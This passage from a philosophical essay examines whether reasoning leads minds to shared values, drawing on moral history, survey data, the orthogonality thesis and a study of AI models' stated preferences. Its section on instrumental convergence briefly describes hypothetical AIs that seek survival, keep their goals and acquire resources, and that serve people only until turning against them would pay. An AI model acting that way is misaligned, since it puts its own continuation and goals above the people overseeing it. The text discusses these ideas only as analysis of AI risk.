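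| Realism, with moral truths that only some psychologies can discover (Chappell) | They agree with us only if they started with similar dispositions |
| Realism, with moral truths that nobody can discover | Nothing in particular |
| Moral facts fixed by what all rational agents would want (Michael Smith) | They come to want the same things to be done in the same circumstances |
| Moral principles built into acting for reasons (Korsgaard) | They accept the same basic principle if they are consistent |
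| Values that depend on each agent's other values (Street) | They agree with us to the extent that their starting values resemble ours |
| Noncognitivism | They share our attitudes only where something, such as similar needs, has produced similar attitudes |
| Error theory | They agree that no moral claim is true, though they may keep some rules because they are useful |

Chappell and Street disagree about whether there are independent moral truths, yet they would expect much the same from aliens. Parfit and Korsgaard disagree about where morality gets its authority, but both give us reason to hope for agreement. We could therefore learn a good deal from observing aliens about whether reasoning leads to shared values, but much less about whether moral realism is true. Street imagines an alien investigator who accepts her theory of value for the same reasons she does but values entirely different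 things.

Only some aliens would be a good test of whether reasoning leads to shared values. Chappell notes that sympathy and altruism are more likely to evolve in social animals that gain a lot from cooperating and invest heavily in their young. Aliens like that might share many of our values without having reasoned their way to them. They would probably object to their own pain as well. Street argues that a sensation is not pain unless the creature feeling it is at some level inclined to avoid it. If so, agreement that one's own pain is bad would show little, because even Caligula could agree to that without minding the pain of others.

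A better test would be an intelligent species whose young hatch by the thousand, eat one another and grow up alone. If its members worked out by argument that they ought to protect a stranger's offspring, instincts like ours could hardly explain the agreement. Today's language models have no human ancestors, but they do not provide such a test because they were trained on human writing, which contains our moral conclusions and our arguments for them.

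## Have human values converged over time?

Over the past few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery, torture and dueling, and have given women the vote. Michael Smith pointed to changes like these as evidence that people are converging on moral truths, but he did not examine the history closely. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, examines it closely and concludes that it supports moral realism.

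Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean the broad view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. His argument has four steps.

1. Societies have moved toward this outlook on many issues. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.
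2. The movement does not look random. The changes fit together, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society.
3. Other explanations fail. Genes change too slowly to explain why Americans ended racial segregation laws in the 1960s. Separate local causes would require a huge coincidence, in which slavery became unprofitable just as something unrelated made people favor votes for women.
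4. If people can gradually discover moral truths, we should expect them to converge, as they have on the age of the Earth. The best explanation of the trend is therefore that liberalism is correct.

Huemer thinks that a few people in any society are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its moral errors. They persuade others, most of whom don't work out moral truths for themselves, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Later reformers extended toleration to atheists as well.

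Huemer argues that the injustice of slavery made its end predictable, though he doesn't think injustice physically causes anything. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, people will probably come to see that it is. And people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust.

Huemer's argument is weakest in its claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. He supports this by arguing that reformers are usually more rational than their opponents and hold more influential positions. But Stanovich, West and Toplak found that intelligence does very little to reduce bias toward one's existing views, and influential people have often had the most to lose from reform. For example, Huemer quotes Aristotle defending wars to capture slaves.

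### Self-interest without moral discovery

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, explains the same trend differently. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or attacked, so majorities push for more liberal rules whenever they have the power. No group of nomadic foragers that anthropologists have observed lets one man give orders to another. Farming later produced large, hierarchical societies whose rulers had armies, which made resistance much harder. On this account, modern liberalism is partly a return to an older arrangement.

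One group's success also encourages others. French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man in 1789, and two years later Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of woman. The revolutionaries refused women equality and banned their political clubs. Cofnas asks why these men applied equality only to themselves if they had discovered a moral truth about it.

Some of Huemer's evidence may not involve a change of values. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, but hardly anyone thinks Americans disapproved of murder less then. Cofnas mainly credits better policing and social controls. He also quotes a warrior from the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people with very high rates of killing, who said his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies to stop.

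Self-interest cannot explain why people have become more concerned about animals, which cannot protest or vote. Cofnas explains such cases by empathy, which grows as life becomes safer. A realist could reply that empathy is how we perceive that cruelty is wrong. Cofnas answers, much as Street would, that natural selection gave us empathy because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and cooperate with those who might return the favor.

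The limits of the trend fit Cofnas's account quite well. People have gained equality mostly within their own societies, where they can demand it. No mainstream politician proposes sharing a country's wealth with the whole world according to need. Huemer can reply that reformers have not got that far yet. Cofnas claims to have shown only that realists and anti-realists can both explain the trend, not that realism is false.

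### Arvan's reply

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas has defeated Huemer's argument for moral facts that exist over and above the natural world. But Arvan objects that Cofnas assumes people who pursue their own interests are not tracking moral truth. Some philosophers, in a tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes, think that moral truths are truths about what it is rational to do given one's own ends. If they are right, people who adopted liberal rules out of long-term self-interest were discovering moral truths.

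In David Gauthier's theory, for example, people who compete for scarce goods gain from trading, but markets also impose costs on them, such as pollution. Each person therefore has reason to accept joint rules that limit those costs, and others will freely agree only to rules that treat them fairly. Other theories in this tradition appeal to uncertainty about one's own future or to how bargaining conventions evolve. Arvan thinks historians could test these theories by checking which mechanism moved societies toward liberalism.

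The reply succeeds only if this view counts as realism. It doesn't if realism requires truths independent of everyone's desires, because what serves a person's ends depends on what the person wants. Arvan considers that requirement too strict. The classification matters less than the view's prediction that people will converge as long as the oppressed can make oppression harmful to their oppressors. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from illiberal systems all their lives. A ruler secure against revolt might reason perfectly well and never become a liberal.

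Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, gives reasoning a larger role without assuming independent moral truths. People dislike being caught in an inconsistency. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference or change one of her views. Campaigners for women and racial minorities often argued this way, demanding that people extend to everyone the rights they already accepted. Hopster acknowledges that consistency alone does not favor inclusion, since people can also restore it by narrowing their concern. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, also does without moral realism, arguing that it cannot explain moral progress.

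### Are countries becoming more alike?

Huemer's evidence consists mostly of laws and practices. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) measured values more directly in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely those averages were spread.

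Countries' average answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. A country's distance from the global median typically grew by only about 0.003 per survey wave. But the spread increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. These four questions and those on divorce, suicide and abortion diverged the most, and all seven set individual freedom against obedience to the group.

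The survey has added countries over time, which could have produced this result by itself. Jackson and Medvedev also followed 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Their values differed more in both later decades than in the 1990s, but no more in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

The table compares Australia with Pakistan, using figures from the first and last time each took part, and Canada with Hong Kong, using figures from 2000 to about 2020.

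| Question | Change in each place | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in children | Australia 39% to 18%, Pakistan 32% to 49% | 7 to 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia 0.45 to 0.74, Pakistan 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada 0.49 to 0.74, Hong Kong 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Responsibility is important in children | Canada 53% to 47%, Hong Kong 19% to 52% | 34 to 5 points |

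Societies can change in the same direction without converging. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew because Canadians changed faster. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis by Santos and colleagues in which 39 of 53 countries moved toward values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011. This finding supports Huemer's claim about direction, but it does not show that the countries became more alike.

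Huemer could also reply that forty years is too short to show convergence. Suppose that 100 countries permit a practice and then ban it one by one. They are identical at first, differ most when 50 have banned it, and are identical again at the end. A survey covering only the first half would record divergence. On the seven most divergent questions, the spread did level off in the last three waves. But average views on them barely changed in Asia and Africa, and Pakistanis came to value obedience more, so it is not clear that everyone else is following the West.

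*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) argues that economic growth helps cultures develop in their own directions. It cites answers from Canada and Hong Kong to the question about responsibility, but the gap between the two nearly disappeared. Talhelm's comparison within China fits the argument better. The economies of provinces with a history of rice farming, which required neighbors to cooperate, grew slightly faster than those of wheat provinces between 1982 and 2020. If wealth made people individualistic, the rice provinces should have caught up in individualism. Instead, the correlation between rice farming and collectivist living arrangements rose from 0.18 to 0.38. With only about 30 provinces, this is suggestive at best.

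People's behavior may be converging more than their stated values. Talhelm accepts that as countries modernize, divorce rates usually rise and birth rates fall, which has made family life more similar around the world. But people's opinions of divorce have moved apart. A rising divorce rate may reflect new opportunities to leave a marriage as much as changing views of marriage.

Neighboring countries have also become more alike. Jackson and Medvedev measured how strongly geographic closeness predicted similar values after accounting for wealth, religion and other factors. The standardized effect rose from 0.13 in the third wave (48 countries) to 0.35 in the seventh (52 countries). Regional influence explains this rise more naturally than people everywhere reasoning their way to the same values, because we would expect that to make location matter less over time.

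Eastern Europe shows how such influence might work. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) found in *Clashing Values* that between 1990 and 2014 the formerly communist countries that joined the European Union (EU) moved toward Western views on individual freedom, while the gap between the EU and its eastern neighbors grew. They trace the new divide to identities that are rooted in different religious traditions and that rulers have increasingly emphasized. Selection may have contributed too, because the EU admits only countries that meet its standards on democracy and human rights.

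### Why did countries abolish slavery?

Huemer's best example is slavery, which almost every society once accepted and every country has now outlawed. If people abolished it because they recognized that it was wrong, we might expect abolition to have come soon after they heard good arguments for it. But Hopster, drawing on work by Pleasants, points out that people had disputed the morality of slavery well before abolitionists gained much ground. The campaigns succeeded only after wage labor offered a competitive alternative. Until then, many people may have found it hard to imagine doing without slaves.

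Trade therefore helps explain the timing, but it cannot be the full explanation. Planters in the American South fought a war to keep slavery, which they probably would not have done if it had become unprofitable. And many abolitionists had nothing to gain from ending it.

Argument helps explain what the abolitionists wanted. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read aloud the new state constitution's declaration that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. White colonists had used the same principle against Britain, and she asked the court to apply it consistently. Cofnas sees this as one group's self-interest inspiring another's, and suspects that she won because Massachusetts already had a strong abolitionist movement. Even if he is right, her argument gave judges who did not share her interest in being free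 a reason to agree.

Defenders of slavery could avoid the inconsistency by claiming that Black people were inferior. Abolitionists had to overcome that claim and the ignorance of people who had never seen a slave ship. They handed out drawings of conditions on board, and Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to arouse sympathy. Cofnas treats both as appeals to empathy, but the drawings also showed people what was happening. Those who already thought it wrong to torment innocent people could change their minds about slavery by learning the facts.

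Religion supported both abolition and slavery. Quakers were among the first to organize against the slave trade, and many other abolitionists were devout Christians. But Christians had accepted slavery for most of their history, and a passage in Exodus spares a master from punishment for beating a slave who recovers within a day or two. Faith gave the movement organizers and conviction, but it cannot by itself explain why believers changed their minds when they did.

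Where slaveholders resisted abolition, more powerful opponents imposed it. Abraham Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation partly to help win the Civil War, and Union armies enforced it as they advanced. Britain used treaties and its navy to press other countries to give up the slave trade. Some governments may have abolished slavery mainly because more powerful ones expected it of them.

*The dynamics of moral progress*, which also uses abolition as its example, concludes that changing social and economic conditions are the main cause of moral progress, though they are closely tied to changes in belief. This seems right for abolition. Argument mattered most where the audience already accepted a principle and had been making an exception to it. Abolition is therefore better evidence of people reasoning from shared premises than of people with different principles reasoning their way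 to the same truth.

### When societies influence one another

Societies that copy one another are not separate pieces of evidence, a difficulty that researchers who compare cultures call Galton's problem. Huemer charts the abolition of slavery in 49 countries, but these were far fewer than 49 independent discoveries. Hopster adds that the issues also influenced one another. Opponents of slavery and of racism shared arguments, and movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed the language of rights from each other. These influences account for much of the coincidence that Huemer wanted to explain.

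Copying does not show that a belief is false. Huemer points out that most of us believe the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because experts told us so, and we are right to trust them because they used a reliable method. He thinks we can trust our culture's view of slavery for a similar reason. But then the evidence is how the first reformers reached their view, and the number of countries that later adopted it adds little. A trend among connected societies can show that a value spreads well. To find out whether it spread because of good arguments, historians have to look at what persuaded people, and whether those who had nothing to gain and faced no pressure were persuaded too.

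Societies that reached the same values without contact would be better evidence. The foragers whom Cofnas describes may come closest, since groups as far apart as the Amazon and the Australian outback all refused to let one man rule the others. But self-interest easily explains their agreement, which makes it weaker evidence for Huemer's view. They shared meat and protected one another from bullies within the group, but many groups were almost permanently at war with their neighbors.

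## Does agreeing about what is good change what an agent wants?

People often agree about what they ought to do and then don't do it. A man might believe for years that he should give a tenth of his income to charity and still give nothing. If highly capable reasoners are like him, they could come to share the same moral beliefs and still pursue different goals.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis, the best-known claim about how intelligence relates to goals. On this view, a brilliant AI might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or, in the standard example, to make as many paperclips as it can.

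By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The man Parfit imagines, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, may be irrational but could still plan superbly. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom does not rely on that view. Even if some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire for something else, or might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

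Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He says the literal version is false, because an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent. He sets such goals aside and argues that anyone who rejects the rest of the thesis must believe there is some other goal that no highly capable agent could have. A society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to build an agent with that goal would fail, even if its members' lives depended on success, and no course of training or evolution could produce one either. It is very hard to believe that making paperclips is such a goal.

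### Possible minds and likely minds

Armstrong's argument makes it plausible that an intelligent paperclip maximizer could exist, but not that one is likely. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that we could easily give a superintelligent agent any goal we liked.

Some goals may also last only in certain environments. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a weak thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in some environment, from a strong one, that they can be combined in every environment. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes an environment that would be a problem for the strong thesis. A more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and threatens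 to destroy it, along with every paperclip in reach, unless it rewrites its own goal. If it obeys, its captor will maintain 10^17 paperclips, so the maximizer gets more paperclips if it stops wanting them.

To say which goals a mind is likely to have, we need to know how it acquires them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values are never wholly separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible, but it gives us reason to expect only that an intelligent creature will have some values, not that all intelligent creatures will have the same ones. Crows and octopuses, for example, both learn what serves their needs, but they have different needs.

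In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that common training methods already separate goals from abilities. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward, and developers can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in endless circles because that scored points. Dung leaves open whether developers could teach a system the full range of real-world skills whichever reward they chose. If they couldn't, very capable systems might have a narrower range of goals.

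In an earlier draft of his paper, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong considers the stronger claim that every superintelligence people built would end up with one of a few goals. For this to be true, all designers who tried to give one a different goal would have to fail, even if they foresaw the problem. Armstrong also asks why design mistakes should lead to fewer goals rather than more. A believer in moral convergence has to answer that the mistakes don't matter, because intelligence itself leads minds toward the truth.

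### The argument from moral truth

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives that answer in six steps.

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
3. They therefore tend to have more true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a reason and a motive not to do it.
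5. Superintelligent agents will therefore probably have goals that fit their mostly true moral beliefs.
6. So superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

The conclusion is only about what is likely, so the possibility of a paperclip maximizer does not refute it. If the argument fails, it must fail at one of its steps.

Suppose that moral realism is true, as most philosophers in the 2020 survey thought. Intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, but mostly about things they have some reason to investigate. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. A paperclip maximizer would need to know what people think is wrong in order to predict them, but whether they are right might make no difference to the number of paperclips. The argument for convergence also requires that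 a good reasoner could discover moral truths from any starting point, which even some realists, such as Chappell, doubt.

Internalists about moral motivation think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think she could sincerely make that judgment and not be motivated at all, so any motivation has to come from something else, such as a wish to be a good person. Specialists in the 2020 survey were about evenly split between the two views. If externalism is true, a superintelligence could know every moral truth without being motivated to act on any of them.

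Internalism helps the argument less than it seems to. Many internalists say only that a moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI may be neither. These internalists also usually accept that other motives can outweigh the moral one.

Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics and have no inclination to act on them. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist but deny that she is really making moral judgments, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. In the same way, they can accept that a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, and deny only that it was really making a moral judgment.

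The argument from moral truth therefore seems to depend on an ambiguity. If having a moral belief only requires the ability to answer moral questions correctly, then intelligence may well lead to moral beliefs, but those beliefs may not motivate anyone. If it also requires being moved by the belief, we need some further reason to think that intelligence leads to moral beliefs. A realist could reply that the professor has failed to understand something that a truly intelligent being would understand. But this reply makes moral insight part of intelligence, and an AI without that insight could still plan well enough to be dangerous.

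Uncertainty also builds up with each step of the argument. Suppose there is an 80% chance that moral realism is true, an 80% chance that intelligence would then reveal the moral truths, and an 80% chance that those truths would then motivate strongly enough to override other motives. The chance that all three hold is only about 51%. A superintelligence might still be moral for another reason, such as careful design.

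### Could an agent reason its way to a better goal?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligence could reason about everything except whether its goals are worth having. If a Go-playing AI can work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, they see no reason why it couldn't also work out that killing people is bad.

Häggström replies that a paperclip maximizer could consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead, but it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. It would therefore choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be the one it already had. If it switched because ecosystems were worthier, Häggström says, its goal could never have been simply to maximize paperclips.

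This reply is sound for an agent with a single fixed goal, but largely by definition, and many minds may not have such a goal. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, and that someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to love it for its own sake. Häggström attributes much of our flexibility to confusion about what we really want, but an AI might be as confused as we are. Reflection could then change its goals a great deal, though the result might depend heavily on the mix of goals it started with.

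### Do ethicists act on their opinions?

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, asked whether thinking about what is right affects how professional ethicists live. In one study they surveyed 573 professors at American universities, and in another they sent professors emails that appeared to come from students.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
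| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Thought a typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to the student emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Although ethicists condemned eating meat far more often than professors outside philosophy did, they were only slightly less likely to have eaten it the night before. They reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did, but about as much as professors outside philosophy. The researchers promised some of the ethicists a $10 donation to charity for returning the survey, and 59% replied with or without the offer.

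Ethicists voted as often as other professors and left as much trash behind at conferences as other philosophers did. In leading libraries, obscure ethics books were more likely to be missing than other obscure philosophy books (8.5% against 5.7%). Across 17 measures, ethicists broke the norm an average of 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Ethicists also did not act on their own opinions more consistently. The correlation between opinion and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

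Two replications found similar results. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed professors in German-speaking countries and found that ethicists behaved no better overall, though they held stricter views on eating meat and reported eating less of it. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 368 professors in mainland China. Ethicists there differed from their colleagues mainly in paying academic membership fees and in their views and habits on meat. Yet they rated their agreement that philosophical reflection improves conduct at 7.6 out of 9 on average. Both replications relied on self-reports, and only 8% of the professors Hou and colleagues contacted replied.

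These studies compare people who have thought more about ethics with people who have thought less, not more intelligent people with less intelligent ones. They also don't refute internalism, because an ethicist who thinks eating steak is wrong may feel a real but weak reluctance and order it anyway. The results do count against the idea that better moral arguments reliably lead to better conduct, at least in people whose habits are already formed.

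Students seem somewhat easier to influence. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports an experiment in which students at a Californian university read and discussed an argument that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. The share who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 whose campus food purchases the researchers could trace, meat fell from 30% of purchases to 23%, but stayed constant in a comparison group. Half of the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions.

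The effect may not last. After economics students at another college learned about meat's effects on health and the climate, their meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually rose again over the year. The argument about factory farms also had an advantage that a general case for morality would lack, because most students presumably disliked cruelty to animals already and the argument could connect their lunch to that. A reader who was indifferent to suffering could have followed every step and still bought meat.

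### Opposite goals, similar plans

Agents who don't share any final goals may still want many of the same things. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that wanted more digits of pi and an AI that wanted to cure malaria would both want more computers. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might want extra resources to keep checking that there were 32.

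The same is true of people on opposite sides of a dispute. Suppose Helen is campaigning for a new dam and Tom against it. Both raise money, hire lawyers and guard their reputations for honesty, because nobody will work with a campaigner who breaks promises. They might give the same answers to a questionnaire about how much they value money, knowledge and trustworthiness.

Seeing what each agent would give up would make it easier to tell whether they share goals or only means. If Helen and Tom both wanted the dam, she would gladly let him have a donation that he could spend better than she could. Since they don't, she would rather the money were destroyed than given to him. Two agents who share only their means may be worse enemies because they compete for the same things.

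Shared means can also support good behavior for a while. Bostrom warns that an AI devoted to calculating pi might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get more digits, and turn against people as soon as it wasn't. How much such agents have in common also depends on their situation. An agent may not find it worth seeking more resources if it has no easy way to gather and use them, or if its rivals have already taken them.

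### How much agreement would be enough?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether people will eventually agree closely enough to create a future that is nearly as good as possible. They think only a narrow range of futures would be that good. Their standard is widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, which means that most people with power arrive at the correct view of what makes the future good and want to bring that future about. Wanting something that happens to be good is not enough, so a woman who fights racism meets the standard only if she would work on something else on learning that it mattered more.

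Moorhouse and MacAskill discount much of today's moral agreement because it concerns means rather than ends. Nearly everyone values health, for instance, whether they think a good life consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants. With primitive technology, both groups would favor curing diseases. With very advanced technology, the first group might favor endless undifferentiated bliss and the second a life full of projects.

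They doubt that their standard would be met, whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but the truth would probably strike most of them as strange, even alien. If externalism is right, they might believe it without acting on it. If internalism is right, they might avoid learning it, as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If realism is false, what people ought to do may be much closer to what they want, but there is little reason to expect them all to want the same thing. People might still converge if they all reflected in the same ideal way, but an anti-realist has no obvious grounds for calling any one way of reflecting correct.

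Moral views also have many free parameters, or details that a general principle leaves open. Two classical utilitarians, who both think that the best future has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, can still disagree about what pleasure is and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has had yet. People with other views must decide how to trade one good against another, and how much weight to give their intuitions when these conflict with a simple theory. If two people had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, they would have only a 35% chance of agreeing on all ten.

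The case against convergence is stronger if realism is false. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who set out from one spot are still close together after 10 meters but may be far apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes they walk in different directions. Parfit thought they were climbing the same mountain, and if he was right, they would get closer as they climbed.

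Even if realism is true, the moral truth does not have to be alien to us. A realist who thinks moral facts are facts about what helps creatures flourish would expect many of them to be familiar. People can also come to accept ideas they would once have found bizarre, as they did with the abolition of slavery. And it is hard to avoid an unwelcome truth without first suspecting what it is. The students who read about factory farms had little chance to decide beforehand whether they wanted to be persuaded.

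The standard also matters less if, contrary to what Moorhouse and MacAskill think, a future that got nine of the ten questions right would be almost as good as one that got all ten. People could then disagree about the last question without losing much. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade than in full convergence. People with conventional values might turn the Milky Way into the kind of utopia they like and leave the other galaxies to utilitarians who care most about the total amount of happiness. Each side could get nearly everything it wanted without changing its mind.

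## Do the stated values of AI models grow more alike with capability?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this question, found that AI models with higher test scores had more similar preferences when choosing between pairs of possible outcomes. The researchers suspect that the models learned these preferences from much of the same text. Some of the trend may not be real, because weaker models give noisier answers, and noise makes models look more different than they are.

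### From choices to utilities

The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the letter A or B as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, 10 in each order, because some models favor whichever option comes first. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only 8,965, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value and that they had rarely compared.

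They then estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favors it. Their method, called a Thurstonian model, assumes that the utility of an outcome varies a little from one answer to the next. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the AI model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

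where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that receiving a horse has an average utility of 1, receiving a kayak has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The expression inside the outer brackets is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the AI model should choose the horse about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that come closest to reproducing the choices the AI model actually made.

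This works only if the choices are fairly consistent. If a model prefers the horse to the kayak, the kayak to a coffee mug and the mug to the horse, no set of utilities can fit all three choices. To test this, the researchers held back some pairs and checked how well the utilities predicted the choices between them. The predictions were right 92% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy tended to rise with a model's score on the MMLU general-knowledge exam (a correlation of 0.76).

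### How similar were the models?

Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's list of 500 utilities with the others' using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. Across 21 models, similarity was much higher among those with high MMLU scores than among those with low scores.

They also grouped each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score, measured the spread of the five utilities for each outcome, and averaged it over all outcomes. The spread shrank as scores rose, with a correlation of −97.6%.

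This test can detect disagreement. When a model answered as various American politicians, the utilities it expressed as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those it expressed as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the similarity comes mainly from pretraining on overlapping data, and do not attribute it to reasoning. They point out that large models also come to represent facts about the world in similar ways. But they did not vary the pretraining data, so their explanation is a guess. They also retrained one model to have different preferences, which shows that later training matters too.

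### Few developers, overlapping groups

The 21 models came from only four developers: Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The comparison left out the Anthropic and xAI models tested elsewhere in the study. Models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so we would expect them to resemble each other regardless of capability.

Having the same developer doesn't explain why similarity rose, since this was true of 7 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight most capable models and 9 of the 28 among the eight least capable. But the small number of developers does limit how far we can generalize. All eight of the top models came from Alibaba, Meta or OpenAI, and three were closely related versions of Meta's Llama. If those three companies had happened to use similar data for their larger models, the chart would look much the same.

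The correlation of −97.6% also makes the trend look more regular than it probably was. Each point describes a group of five models, and the groups for two neighboring models can share four or all five members. The 21 models could form only four groups of five without overlap. Averaging over overlapping groups smooths out irregularities, just as a five-day average of spring temperatures rises more steadily than the daily readings.

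The most capable model in the comparison was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Today's best models are far more capable, so extending the trend to them would be a guess.

### Noise can look like disagreement

Weak AI models may disagree with one another because they are guessing rather than because they hold different values. Similarly, on a geography quiz, older students mostly write the same answers, while younger students' answers differ because they guess.

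Psychologists have long used a formula to calculate how much difference this makes. The reliability of a measurement is how well it correlates with a second measurement of the same thing. If the errors in two measurements are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability)

Suppose the true correlation between any two models' utilities is 0.8, whether the models are weak or strong. The table shows the correlation a researcher would observe if both models were equally reliable.

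| Reliability of each model's utilities | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |

The observed correlation more than triples from the first row to the last, although the models' underlying values grow no more alike. The same argument applies to cosine similarity, which equals correlation when each list of utilities averages zero. Noise would also widen the spread among neighboring models, because random errors push their utilities in different directions.

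These reliabilities are invented, but there is good evidence that weaker models are noisier. Mazeika and colleagues found that weaker models' preferences more often formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and were more affected by the order of the options. Utilities stayed very stable under translation, typing errors, new labels for the options, and long stretches of unrelated software code, but the researchers ran these tests only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both were among the eight most capable models, so the tests don't show how reliable the weakest ones were.

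Researchers could correct for noise by estimating each model's utilities twice from separate sets of answers. The correlation between the two estimates would measure their reliability, which researchers could use to correct the correlations between models. If the corrected similarity still rose with capability, the case for convergence would be much stronger. For the weakest models, though, small errors in estimated reliability would make the correction imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.24 implies a true correlation of 0.8 if both reliabilities are 0.30, but 0.96 if they are 0.25.

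A simpler check is to compare weak models with strong ones. If weak models were noisy versions of strong models, a weak model should resemble a strong one more than it resembles another weak one, because only one of the two lists would be noisy. With the figures above, the correlation would be 0.43 between a weak model and a strong one, and 0.24 between two weak ones. But when Wang and colleagues had models choose between work tasks, weak models tended to agree more with other weak models than with strong ones, which noise alone would not produce. Weak models may share some preferences that strong models lack, or they may misunderstand the tasks in similar ways.

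### Different values, or none?

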